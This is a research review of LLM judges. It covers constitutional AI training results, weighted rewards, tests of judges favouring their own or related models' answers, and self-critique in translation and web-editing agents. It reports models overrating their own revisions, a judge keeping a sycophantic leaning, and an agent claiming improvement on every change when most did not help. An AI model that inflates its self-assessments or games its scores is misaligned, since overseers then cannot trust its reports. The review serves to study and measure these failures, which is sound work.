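The researchers got different results when they fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model on 11,230 conversations using 58 of Anthropic's principles. Another copy of Llama-3-8B compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's under each principle. The trained model won 62.7 per cent of comparisons on non-aggression and 62.0 per cent on caution about medical advice, but only 24.7 per cent on putting humanity first. The researchers conclude that models learn negative principles more easily than positive, abstract ones, although the worst result they list, 23.3 per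 cent, was on a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity.

The trained model won 45.5 per cent of the time, averaged over all 58 principles. By this judge's assessment, training on the constitution made the answers fit its principles slightly less well overall, even though the model improved on safety tests. The fact that a principle is in the constitution is therefore no evidence that the model has learned it.

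A second model, trained on only 15 of the 58 principles, did about as well. The researchers chose the 15 partly by dropping principles that led the judge to the same choices as others. So a long constitution may contain far fewer separate instructions than sentences, at least as a given judge applies it.

### A different constitution with everything else the same

An early experiment shows that the text can still matter. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They trained one model on a constitution made from the most widely supported statements and another on Anthropic's constitution of the time, keeping everything else in the training the same. About half of the ideas in the two texts overlapped, but the public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on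 access for people with disabilities.

The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and school maths, and human raters saw little difference between them. Since the training method was the same, the result is evidence that changing the principles can change a bias.

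It is less clear which principle was responsible. The public model also declined to give opinions more often on a separate survey of political questions. On BBQ, when a question leaves out necessary information, the correct response is that the answer is unknown. If the model was equally reluctant to answer there, that reluctance alone could explain some of the improvement.

Researchers edited the public's statements to produce the final text. They removed some, merged others and rewrote the rest as instructions to a judge. They stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution had 95. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

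### Turning a constitution into weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Claude Opus 4.7 drew 329 criteria from Claude's constitution. Each covers one behaviour and includes guidance for the grader and the passage it is based on. Many of the behaviours rarely arose in the experiments, so the researchers kept an active set of 89 criteria, made up of those whose scores varied enough to distinguish between answers and any they planned to adjust.

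The model being trained did the judging. The researchers worked with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and had each model score a set of candidate answers on the 89 items. They also gave the model the full constitution and asked it to pick the best candidate, then the best of those left, until it had ranked them all. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

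Here s is the answer's score on an item and w is the item's weight. The weights are fitted with the Plackett–Luce method, which assumes that the chance of picking an answer at each step of the ranking is proportional to exp(reward). The fitted weights are the ones that make the model's actual rankings most probable. With only two candidates, the chance of picking an answer is given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

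If two equally accurate answers score 2 and 0 for sycophancy, and the fitted weight on sycophancy is +0.3, the sycophantic answer gets 0.6 more reward and should win about 65 per cent of the time. A developer who sees that weight can change it to −0.3 without new labels, and the sycophantic answer should then win about 35 per cent of the time. In the experiments, the researchers used the edited reward to select the best candidate for each prompt, then fine-tuned the model on the selected answers.

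The weights can also shift the balance between conflicting principles. On requests where the more helpful answer was also less safe, raising the weights on four helpfulness items made all three models more helpful and more harmful. A developer still has to choose the balance, but can do so openly by setting the weights instead of leaving the choice to the judge.

#### Sycophancy

To measure sycophancy, the grader obtained a fresh answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how far the judgment had changed. An item that only looked for praise would have counted deserved praise for a good poem as sycophancy.

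The fitted weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. All three models ranked the answers using the same constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Gemma's positive weight is the most direct sign in any of these studies that a judge can keep a leaning despite a written instruction against it. It isn't conclusive, because a weight fitted alongside 88 others can turn positive if flattering answers also had some merit that no item captured.

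To correct the weight, the researchers added a penalty for sycophancy and for its opposite, contradicting users to appear independent. They asked the trained models to rate the same piece of writing out of five, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models, though some difference remained even under the strongest. The training texts were poems and maths solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments.

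#### Gender bias

The other defence limits what the reward can learn. The researchers asked models to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one in an occupation where women held at least 90 per cent of the posts and the other where they held at most 10 per cent. The researchers changed only the person's name and pronouns. A model that ignored gender would follow the stereotype in half of its recommendations.

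The researchers then corrupted the preference labels on purpose. Each label that went against the stereotype had a probability q of being flipped to agree with it. At q = 0, between 52 and 58 per cent of labels followed the stereotype, depending on the model, and at q = 1 all of them did. If 55 per cent follow it at the start, q = 0.4 raises the share to 73 per cent.

Conventional reward models learned the bias from these labels and passed it on to the policies trained on their selections. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. When the reward was built from named items, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little as q rose.

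The discrimination item records whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, but not which gender benefited. A weight on it can therefore discourage unequal treatment, but can't reward sending women to one job and men to another. That bias could still enter through another item that correlates with the stereotype.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers trained the conventional reward models on 400 job preferences, all exposed to the corruption, but fitted the item weights to 200 such preferences and about 600 unaltered rankings from their other experiments. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from the unaltered rankings diluting the corruption. The imbalance is smaller than it looks because the conventional models had already learned from other preference data, but a test with the same data for both would be more convincing.

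#### What the items cannot fix

The same model still scores the items. If Gemma does not detect flattery in an answer, a heavier penalty on flattery won't affect that answer's score. The researchers think such scoring errors explain part of the remaining difference in ratings. The final tests of sycophancy and gender bias did not depend on the model's self-assessment, since they compared its ratings and recommendations across versions of the same prompt.

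The experiments also gave the policy little chance to game the items, because it learned from answers selected from a fixed pool. Reinforcement learning would let it search for new answers that score well without being any better. Any behaviour missing from the list could also grow unnoticed if it helped raise the scores. The researchers leave open how well their rewards would hold up under reinforcement learning.

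Finally, somebody has to choose the items. Here, a Claude model drafted the list from Anthropic's constitution, and the researchers decided what to revise and keep. Beltoft and colleagues argue that every constitution reflects its authors' position, and that hiding this only makes its partiality harder to challenge. Two of the 89 items, for example, measure how fully an answer argues the liberal and the conservative side of a question. That division suits the American political questions in the experiments, but a developer in Denmark, the setting Beltoft and colleagues have in mind, might well divide the sides differently.

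## Testing whether a judge favours its own answers

Written principles don't determine the better answer in many pairs, so the judge has to decide, and a judge that wrote one of the two answers may favour it. Self-preference means favouring one's own answer more than its quality justifies, and quality is hard to measure. A judge that picks its own answer in 80 of 100 pairs may be biased, or it may have written the better answer 80 times. Researchers have refined the test since 2024, and much of what early measurements counted as self-preference has turned out to be something else.

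### Recognising one's own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities, because swapping the two summaries often changed its choice. This happened in 25 per cent of pairs for GPT-4, 58 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 89 per cent for Llama 2.

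The scores contained a sign of bias even without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's. The two scores add up to 1.3, but they would add up to 1 if the judges agreed about quality. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1 for every pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair must have favoured its own summaries. We can't tell from the sum which judge did, or whether it did so because it recognised its own writing. A model that likes short summaries will probably write them too, so it could favour its own without recognising them.

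To test recognition, the researchers asked each model which of two summaries it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on this task with 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90 per cent, and their self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. The researchers also fine-tuned other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or vowel count, or always answering "1", and found the same relationship between recognition and self-preference.

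Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. They also report that fine-tuning made the judges more confident in general. If a judge already leaned slightly towards its own summary on both questions, extra confidence alone would raise both scores. In another test, they labelled the summaries with the wrong authors. On one news collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name, which suggests that authorship affects their choices. The false labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one.

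### Separating bias from merit

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with known answers: 500 maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). Eleven models judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. The judges could declare a tie, and the researchers also recorded a tie when a judge's choice changed with the order of the two answers.

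Models that solved more problems voted for themselves more often, and they were also more accurate judges. Pairs where exactly one answer is right are useful for checking whether those self-votes were justified. On maths pairs of this kind, about 97 per cent of the self-votes by Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, went to a correct answer, so by that measure its self-preference was almost entirely justified.

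Yet when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent right, it still chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time on maths and 73 per cent on general knowledge. These results are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with an opponent's in 100 pairs where only one answer is right, and its own is right in 96. If it chooses its own answer in 94 of those 96 pairs and in three of the other four, then 94 of its 97 votes for itself are correct, but it has still rejected the right answer in three of the four pairs where it was wrong.

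Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show with a little algebra why an overall rate of self-votes hides this. Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Let L be the judge's average probability of voting for itself in those pairs (legitimate self-preference), and I the same average in the pairs where its answer is worse (illegitimate self-preference). Then

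self-vote rate − Acc = (1 − Acc) × I − Acc × (1 − L)

The first term on the right is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and the second is the share in which it rejects its own answer when it is better. If Acc is 0.8, L is 0.9 and I is 0.4, both terms equal 0.08 and the difference is zero. An auditor comparing the self-vote rate with the judge's true win rate would find no bias, although the judge picks its own answer in 40 per cent of the comparisons where that answer is worse.

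### The equally wrong answer

A high value of I still does not prove self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. Chen and colleagues' test cannot distinguish this inability from self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues add a control. For each question x on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, they look for a third model whose answer also lost to that opponent. The judge then compares the third model's answer with the opponent's. Write s(a, b) for the probability that the judge votes for answer a over answer b. The quantity of interest is

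Δ(x) = s(judge's losing answer, opponent's answer) − s(third model's losing answer, opponent's answer)

If several other models also failed, the second term is the average over all of them. The average of Δ over N such questions is the remaining self-preference. Dividing it by its standard error, √(Var(Δ) / N), gives the usual t statistic for paired measurements. The null hypothesis is that the average is zero or less.

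A judge might answer 200 questions wrongly that its opponent answered correctly. If it gives its own wrong answers an average probability of 40 per cent against the right ones, and gives other models' wrong answers 35 per cent against the same right answers, only 5 points of what looks like serious favouritism are specific to its own answers. If the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 2.1 points and t is about 2.4, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred tries. With only 50 questions, t would be about 1.2 and the same 5 points could easily be chance.

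The other 35 points still matter to anyone training on the labels, because each wrong vote is a wrong label whatever its cause. But they need a different remedy, because replacing this judge with an equally weak model that wrote none of the answers would remove the 5 points and leave the 35.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, they conclude, the judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured. The results for individual judges differ enormously:

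| Judge | Task | Average vote for own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers | Cases | Significant bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended requests | 43.5% | +22.9 points | 324 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-ended requests | 39.1% | +6.8 points | 2,038 | Yes |
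| Gemma-2-27B | Maths | 42.7% | +1.4 points | 99 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | −7.6 points | 2,341 | No |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 | No |

In the abstract, the researchers report that 51 per cent of "examples" in earlier findings keep their statistical significance. The introduction has 50 per cent of experiments losing it and 44 per cent that should show no bias or a negative one. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the main results, 28 (52 per cent) show a significant excess, 21 (39 per cent) show a zero or negative one, and the other five show a positive one that could be chance. The 51 per cent therefore looks like a share of experiments, not of individual comparisons, so an experiment with 20 cases counts as much as one with 2,341. The 44 per cent doesn't match these results.

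The 89.6 per cent figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions in the 50 experiments that didn't involve news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100 per cent, because the excess fell below zero, and they raise the average. In the 28 experiments where bias survived, the control removed between 47 and 97 per cent of it, so a particular judge's self-preference can't be assumed to be a tenth of its raw figure.

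Bias tended to remain after the control in the larger models. On general knowledge, the excess for the five Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. The Llama models showed the same pattern, from −12.6 to +23.3. So the control doesn't overturn Chen and colleagues' warning about strong models that happen to be wrong, but it weakens their finding that a judge becomes less biased if it reasons in writing before the verdict. With written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B's excess fell from +10.3 points to −4.8 on general knowledge but rose from +9.4 to +18.9 on maths.

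#### How good is the match?

Two wrong answers to a maths problem are equally wrong, but the control only ensures that two summaries lost to the same opponent, and one may have lost narrowly. This matters for the news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference and the control turned it negative for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's stand-ins were DeepSeek-V3 and two models with 405 billion parameters, all released well after GPT-4. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, a fair judge would also have given them more votes. Other language models decided which summaries had lost, which is another source of error.

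On average the matching seems reasonable. The win rates of judges and their stand-ins had a correlation of 0.85, and leaving out models from the judge's own family changed little.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute the part that the control removes to uncertainty. As evidence, they measured how evenly each judge split its probability between the two answers, and found that judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were about equally uncertain about other models' wrong answers. But some of that part could instead be the effect that Kim and colleagues found, in which a judge accepts a wrong answer because it made the same mistake.

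The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the test using only stand-ins that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The estimates became noisier, but most were in the same direction as before. Averaged over the maths, knowledge and programming tasks, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13 points and Qwen2.5-32B by 12. Both versions ended in the same mistake, so these judges must have been responding to something in the reasoning or wording.

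### Newer models, and bias in the other direction

Most of the judges in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models, most of them from 2025, on 100 everyday requests. Instead of matching wrong answers, they looked for answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. The researchers then calculated

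self-preference = P(own answer wins) − P(arbitrary answer wins)

An answer wins if the judge picks it in both orders. The first probability covers equal pairs that include the judge's own answer. The second covers equal pairs written by two other models, with one answer designated in advance.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74 per cent of equal pairs, 31 points above its baseline of 43 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19 per cent, 23 points below its baseline of 42 per cent. A judge's bias against its own answers is no safer for training, because it also makes the labels reflect quality less accurately.

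Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for a length or style, but it seems unlikely to remove them fully. When neither answer in a pair is the judge's own, the designated answer is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, so the baseline mostly reflects how often the judge makes the same choice when the order changes. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still score above its baseline, even if it ignores authorship. The same reasoning could explain a negative score for Claude, if it prefers longer answers than it writes.

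A self-preference score near zero can also mislead. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost exactly zero because its choice changed with the order of the answers nearly every time. It picked its own answer consistently in 0.7 per cent of pairs and the designated stranger's answer in 0.7 per cent.

The results also varied between versions of one model. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 2 points, which could be chance, and the later DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 23. A developer who updates the judge needs to repeat the test.

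### Favour for relatives

A judge that wrote neither answer may still be connected to one of them. In many pipelines, one model writes training texts, a second learns from them, and the first or a closely related model grades the second model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the second model's resulting advantage preference leakage.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini, for example, then both compared the student trained on GPT-4o's answers with the student trained on Gemini's. For each student, let w be its win rate according to its own teacher and v its win rate according to the other judge. With m = (w + v) / 2, the student's advantage is

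(w − m) / m

and the preference leakage score is the average for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60 per cent win rate and the other judge gives that student 40 per cent, m is 50 per cent and the score is 20 per cent. This is a relative measure, and here it corresponds to a gap of 20 percentage points between the judges.

The score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B, gave the same pattern. Every high score involves Gemini, so perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have such similar preferences that neither favours its own student over the other's. No person rated these answers, so the score can't show which judge in a pair is further from human opinion.

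Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students:

| Relationship of the judge to the data's author | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author is a student of the judge, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Author is a student of the judge, with different prompts | 22.3% |
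| Close relatives, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Distant relatives, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Whether a student's training traced back to the judge's writing clearly mattered more than whether the two models belonged to the same family. In the second and third rows, the student was trained on the writing of another student that had already picked up the judge's habits, and the advantage hardly shrank.

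Recognition doesn't seem to explain this. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, most did no better than guessing. The answers did carry traces of their teachers, since a small text classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82 per cent of the time. The researchers also had another model rewrite the answers to remove such traces. In this experiment the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 per cent to 9.0 per cent without the original style, and to 9.8 per cent without the original formatting. Judges can evidently favour familiar features without identifying whose they are, so self-recognition is a poor screening test, because a judge that can't recognise its students' answers might still be biased towards them.

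*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, September 2026) found much weaker family effects. The researchers trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to comment on stories. Larger models from the same three families compared the comments in both orders and decided by majority vote. The researchers found that judges favoured their own family only slightly, and say the vote reduced this further. The majority vote also correlated better with human ratings than any single judge did.

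The story study may have reached a different result from Li and colleagues because its judges hadn't supplied any training texts. The reward came from separate scoring models trained on human ratings, so the small models had no special opportunity to learn the judges' habits. They were related to the judges only by name and origin, much like those in the last two rows of the table, where Li and colleagues also found smaller effects. The two studies measure favouritism differently, though, so their figures can't be compared directly.

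A judge from a different company isn't necessarily independent of the policy. If the policy was trained on text written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o may be a less independent judge of it than a larger model from the policy's own family. The developer needs to know which models wrote the training data, but many companies don't disclose this.

### What to run

The equally-wrong-answer control is the best available test for a judge's self-preference, and pipeline owners can run it on their own prompts. It requires questions with known answers or careful human preferences, and answers from several models. The judge should see the real constitution and instructions, because the studies above mostly used a generic request to pick the better answer. If the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, about 220 questions are enough to detect a 5-point bias four times out of five,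 using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Several comparisons on one question shouldn't count as separate questions.

The same comparison can test whether a judge favours answers from related models. The owner can replace the judge's losing answer with one from an earlier version of the policy, a model in the judge's family, or a model trained on the judge's texts, and measure the excess for each group separately. On open-ended tasks, it helps to match the losing answers on length and formatting as well, and to have people rate how much worse each one is than the winning answer.

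A positive result would still not show that training will amplify anything. In many self-labelling pipelines the policy writes both answers in every pair. Suppose that the policy is also the judge, and that the judge adds a fixed bonus to anything it wrote. The log-odds of its verdict are then

quality gap + bonus for (A) − bonus for (B)

and the two equal bonuses cancel. A judge could fail the test badly and produce exactly the same labels as an unbiased one. Self-preference of this kind affects labels only when pairs mix authors, as they can in UltraFeedback, a public collection with answers from many models.

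But the bonus may not be fixed. If the judge favours answers more the closer they are to its own typical writing, two answers will get different bonuses, and training will push the policy further towards its usual style. None of these studies tested this directly. An owner could test it by having the judge compare two equally good answers from the policy, one in the policy's usual style and one in a style it rarely uses, with human raters checking that the quality is equal.

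Even biased labels may have only a small effect on the trained model. Li and colleagues found a leakage score of 23.6 per cent when they trained students directly on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers, but 5.2 per cent when they had those models label pairs of answers and trained the students by direct preference optimisation. The second method is closer to a self-labelling pipeline, but the score still measures how judges rate the students, not whether the students have taken on the judges' habits.

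## Testing whether self-critique improves answers or only the model's opinion of them

A judge's fixed bonus for its own writing should cancel out in self-critique too, since the same model wrote both the earlier answer and the revision. But the model might still score each revision higher because the wording is closer to the model's usual style, or because the revision comes from a step meant to improve the answer.

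To find out, a tester needs two scores for every version of an answer, one from the model and one from outside, on the same scale. Let m_t be the model's average score after t revisions and h_t the average outside score. Revising has then added

(m_t − h_t) − (m_0 − h_0)

to the gap between them. Suppose a model gives its first answers 7 out of 10 and people give them 5. That gap of 2 points is ordinary leniency. If the model gives 9 and people give 6 after three revisions, the gap has grown to 3. The answers have improved, but only half as much as the model's scores suggest. A growing gap is a reason to distrust the model's scores, but whether to keep the revisions depends on the outside score.

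### Ten revisions of a translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran this test on six models of the time, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Each model answered, wrote feedback on its answer and revised it, up to ten times. It kept a revision only if its own score for the new version was higher. The researchers then calculated

bias = (1/n) × Σ (model's score − true score)

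over n answers. Because many small overestimates and a few severe underestimates can average out to zero, they also measured how lopsided the errors were.

In the main task, the models translated 100 sentences into English from each of four languages: Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation scored 0, and a translation lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. For most of the experiment, the true score came from BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation. The researchers rescaled BLEURT's scores to match human scores. The bias grew in all four languages, and by this measure GPT-4's and Gemini's translations did not improve over the ten revisions.

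A graduate student also marked 50 of the Yoruba translations by each of three models, before any revision and after the tenth:

| Model | Human score | Model's own score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 to −15.1 | −6.92 to −0.52 | 8.06 to 14.6 |
| Gemini | −17.3 to −18.3 | −8.92 to −0.72 | 9.62 to 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 to −21.9 | −2.61 to −0.03 | 19.6 to 21.9 |

Gemini's average scores imply a starting gap of about 8.4, so the printed 9.62 may be a mistake and the true growth slightly larger. The human scores are rough because they come from one annotator and 50 sentences, and nobody knows how closely a second annotator would have agreed. But they fit the BLEURT results, and the models' own scores moved far more than the human ones. GPT-3.5's gap grew least only because the model rated its first translations as nearly perfect on a scale with a maximum of 0, which left the gap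 almost no room to grow.

The rule for keeping revisions probably accounts for some of the growth. If a model's score for one unchanged translation varies between readings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of 11 readings will be almost 5 points above the average by luck, except near the ends of the scale. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect without any revising. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.75 points when it translated each sentence once, and 20.9 when it translated each sentence 32 times and they kept the version it scored highest. Having the model score the final version again in a fresh conversation would help separate luck from bias, because a score that was high by luck should fall back toward the average.

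#### Mice and rats

In one example, GPT-4 mistranslated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. It wrote of "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which names the wrong animal, turns the age into a count and reverses the recovery. The annotator and GPT-4 both scored the translation −11.

The first revision described the rats as "healthy" and changed "he added" to "he clarified". The annotator scored it −12 and GPT-4 scored it −10. The second revision used "non-diabetic rats" and changed the verb to "elaborated". All three errors remained and the annotator's score returned to −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation 0, a perfect score.

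The researchers then gave GPT-4 feedback from InstructScore, a program that had access to the reference translation. The feedback identified the location, type and severity of each error but didn't supply the correction. After two revisions, GPT-4 correctly translated the details about the mice, their age and their recovery, and the human score was −1. So GPT-4 could repair the sentence once InstructScore had found the errors. Across the Yoruba sentences, this feedback reduced the bias of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini and improved their translations. This is a best case, though, because developers who already have reference translations have little need for a model to translate the same sentences.

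Larger model size also helped limit the bias. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, bias levelled off after the fifth revision, but it kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

#### What did improve

Revision did help on another task. The models had to write a short text containing about 30 given words, and a program checked whether every word was there. GPT-3.5 succeeded about 2 per cent of the time at first and 20 per cent by around the fifth revision, after which it stopped improving. The share of texts that GPT-3.5 itself marked as complete rose much faster. GPT-4 started at about 40 per cent and was more biased than GPT-3.5 in the early revisions, apparently because one or two missing words are harder to notice than a dozen. The bias also grew with revision on 100 competition maths problems.

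Even the translations became more fluent and easier to understand, though no more accurate, according to a separate scoring program. Xu and colleagues also asked the models to paraphrase another system's translations without trying to improve them. The paraphrases were less accurate than the originals, but the models scored them higher. This fits the idea that a model overrates a text more as the text gets closer to its own style, although the paraphrases may simply have been more fluent.

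### Revisions under a constitution

Anthropic's 2022 results look much better for self-critique. Bai and colleagues scored the first answers and four rounds of revisions with preference models trained only on human labels. The harmlessness score and the score from a model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. After reading examples, the researchers judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later revisions was less obvious.

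Bai and colleagues warn that preference models become less reliable at high scores, so the gains from the later revisions are the least certain. The human labels also came from a period when crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, which they think probably taught their preference models to reward evasion too. If so, a revision could have scored higher just by saying less. They say the revisions were rarely evasive, but they base this on reading examples.

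The revisions were generally less harmful even though many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. Smaller models did worse this way, while large ones did almost as well. In the large models, most of the improvement probably came from the instruction to revise the answer by removing harmful content. Removing it is usually the right change when a prompt is designed to provoke a harmful reply, whatever the critique says.

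This also helps explain why the two studies reached such different results. GPT-4 had to find the errors in its own translation, and its knowledge of Yoruba was too weak for that. Anthropic's model received an instruction that already named the likely fault, which it could often fix by deleting something. Self-critique works best where judging an answer is easier than generating one, and it is much easier to recognise that instructions for hacking a neighbour's wifi are harmful than to spot a mistranslated age.

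The two studies also used different outside standards. If Xu and colleagues had measured fluency, they would have concluded that ten revisions improved the translations. They found otherwise because BLEURT and the annotator could compare each translation with a reference. Anthropic's preference models had no reference answer, so they could have rewarded a reply for merely sounding careful. The model's own scores for its revisions may also have risen faster than the answers improved, as GPT-3.5's did in the word task, but Bai and colleagues' comparison doesn't include those scores.

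### Small models

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the constitutional method with Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's. The model criticised and revised its answers to harmful questions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the results. GPT-4o then chose between pairs of the fine-tuned model's answers, and Zhang used about 5,000 of these choices for direct preference optimisation.

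The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 per cent. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in two-turn conversations, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score dropped by a full point. GPT-4o's labels contributed to the final model, so neither change measures the effect of self-critique alone.

The trained model also tended to get stuck at the end of an answer, repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. A critique that checks only for harm would not flag these, so they ended up in the training data. Zhang thinks a larger model would have done better and suggests having another model clean up the revisions before training. The study tests neither idea, since it covers only one model and has no run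 on cleaned data.

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested critique and revision without training. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and made them less likely to refuse by removing one direction from their internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them.

Revision greatly reduced harm in answers from Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on it, but much less in those from Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Critiques from the latter two often missed the harm, and some recommended ways to improve the harmful answer. When Llama 3.1 failed, its critique had usually identified the problem, but its revision only added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

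The differences may come more from the removal of refusals than from the models themselves. Removing refusals barely affected Llama's score on a test of everyday moral judgement, but cut Qwen's from 73.7 to 53.7 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Qwen now answered "no" almost whenever it was asked if something was wrong, but it still got 82 per cent of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities right. A constitutional pipeline relies on both open-ended critiques and multiple-choice verdicts, so a model that passes a test in one format may fail in the other.

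### Agents that grade their own progress

Self-critique now also happens in agents, models that work on a task over many steps and judge their own progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text.

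One experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's change to a website, with three runs of six changes each. The first relied on the agent's own claim about the change. The second used a stronger model that read the full text of the site, the change and its own earlier verdicts. The third kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

| Who decides | Harmful changes kept | Real gains rejected | Sign-ups at best | Sign-ups at end |
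|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but 56 per cent of its changes did not help or did harm. In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 as the agent removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button. It then added social proof, an email box and a testimonial, all standard marketing advice, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent's claims were right while obvious faults remained and wrong afterwards. Anthropic's revisions may have followed a similar pattern, with the first revision removing most of the harm.

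The first and last rows of the table follow largely from the design. The simulator can't make an error because it defines what counts as one, and the program accepted any edit for which the agent gave a reason. A fairer test of self-judgment would have had the agent score the old and new versions, with the option of answering that nothing had changed. The stronger model's result is more informative but rests on few cases, since 40 and 37.5 per cent are four of ten harmful changes and three of eight gains.

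In a second task, the site had to meet five requirements that anyone could check by reading it, such as having a form and between 40 and 80 words of text. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task, so its errors on the first task came from missing information, as GPT-4's did with the Yoruba sentence. Park and Choi's simulator also had a flaw, since it rewarded the agent for removing email verification. The stronger model rejected that change for what seems a sensible reason, that it would let in unverified sign-ups.

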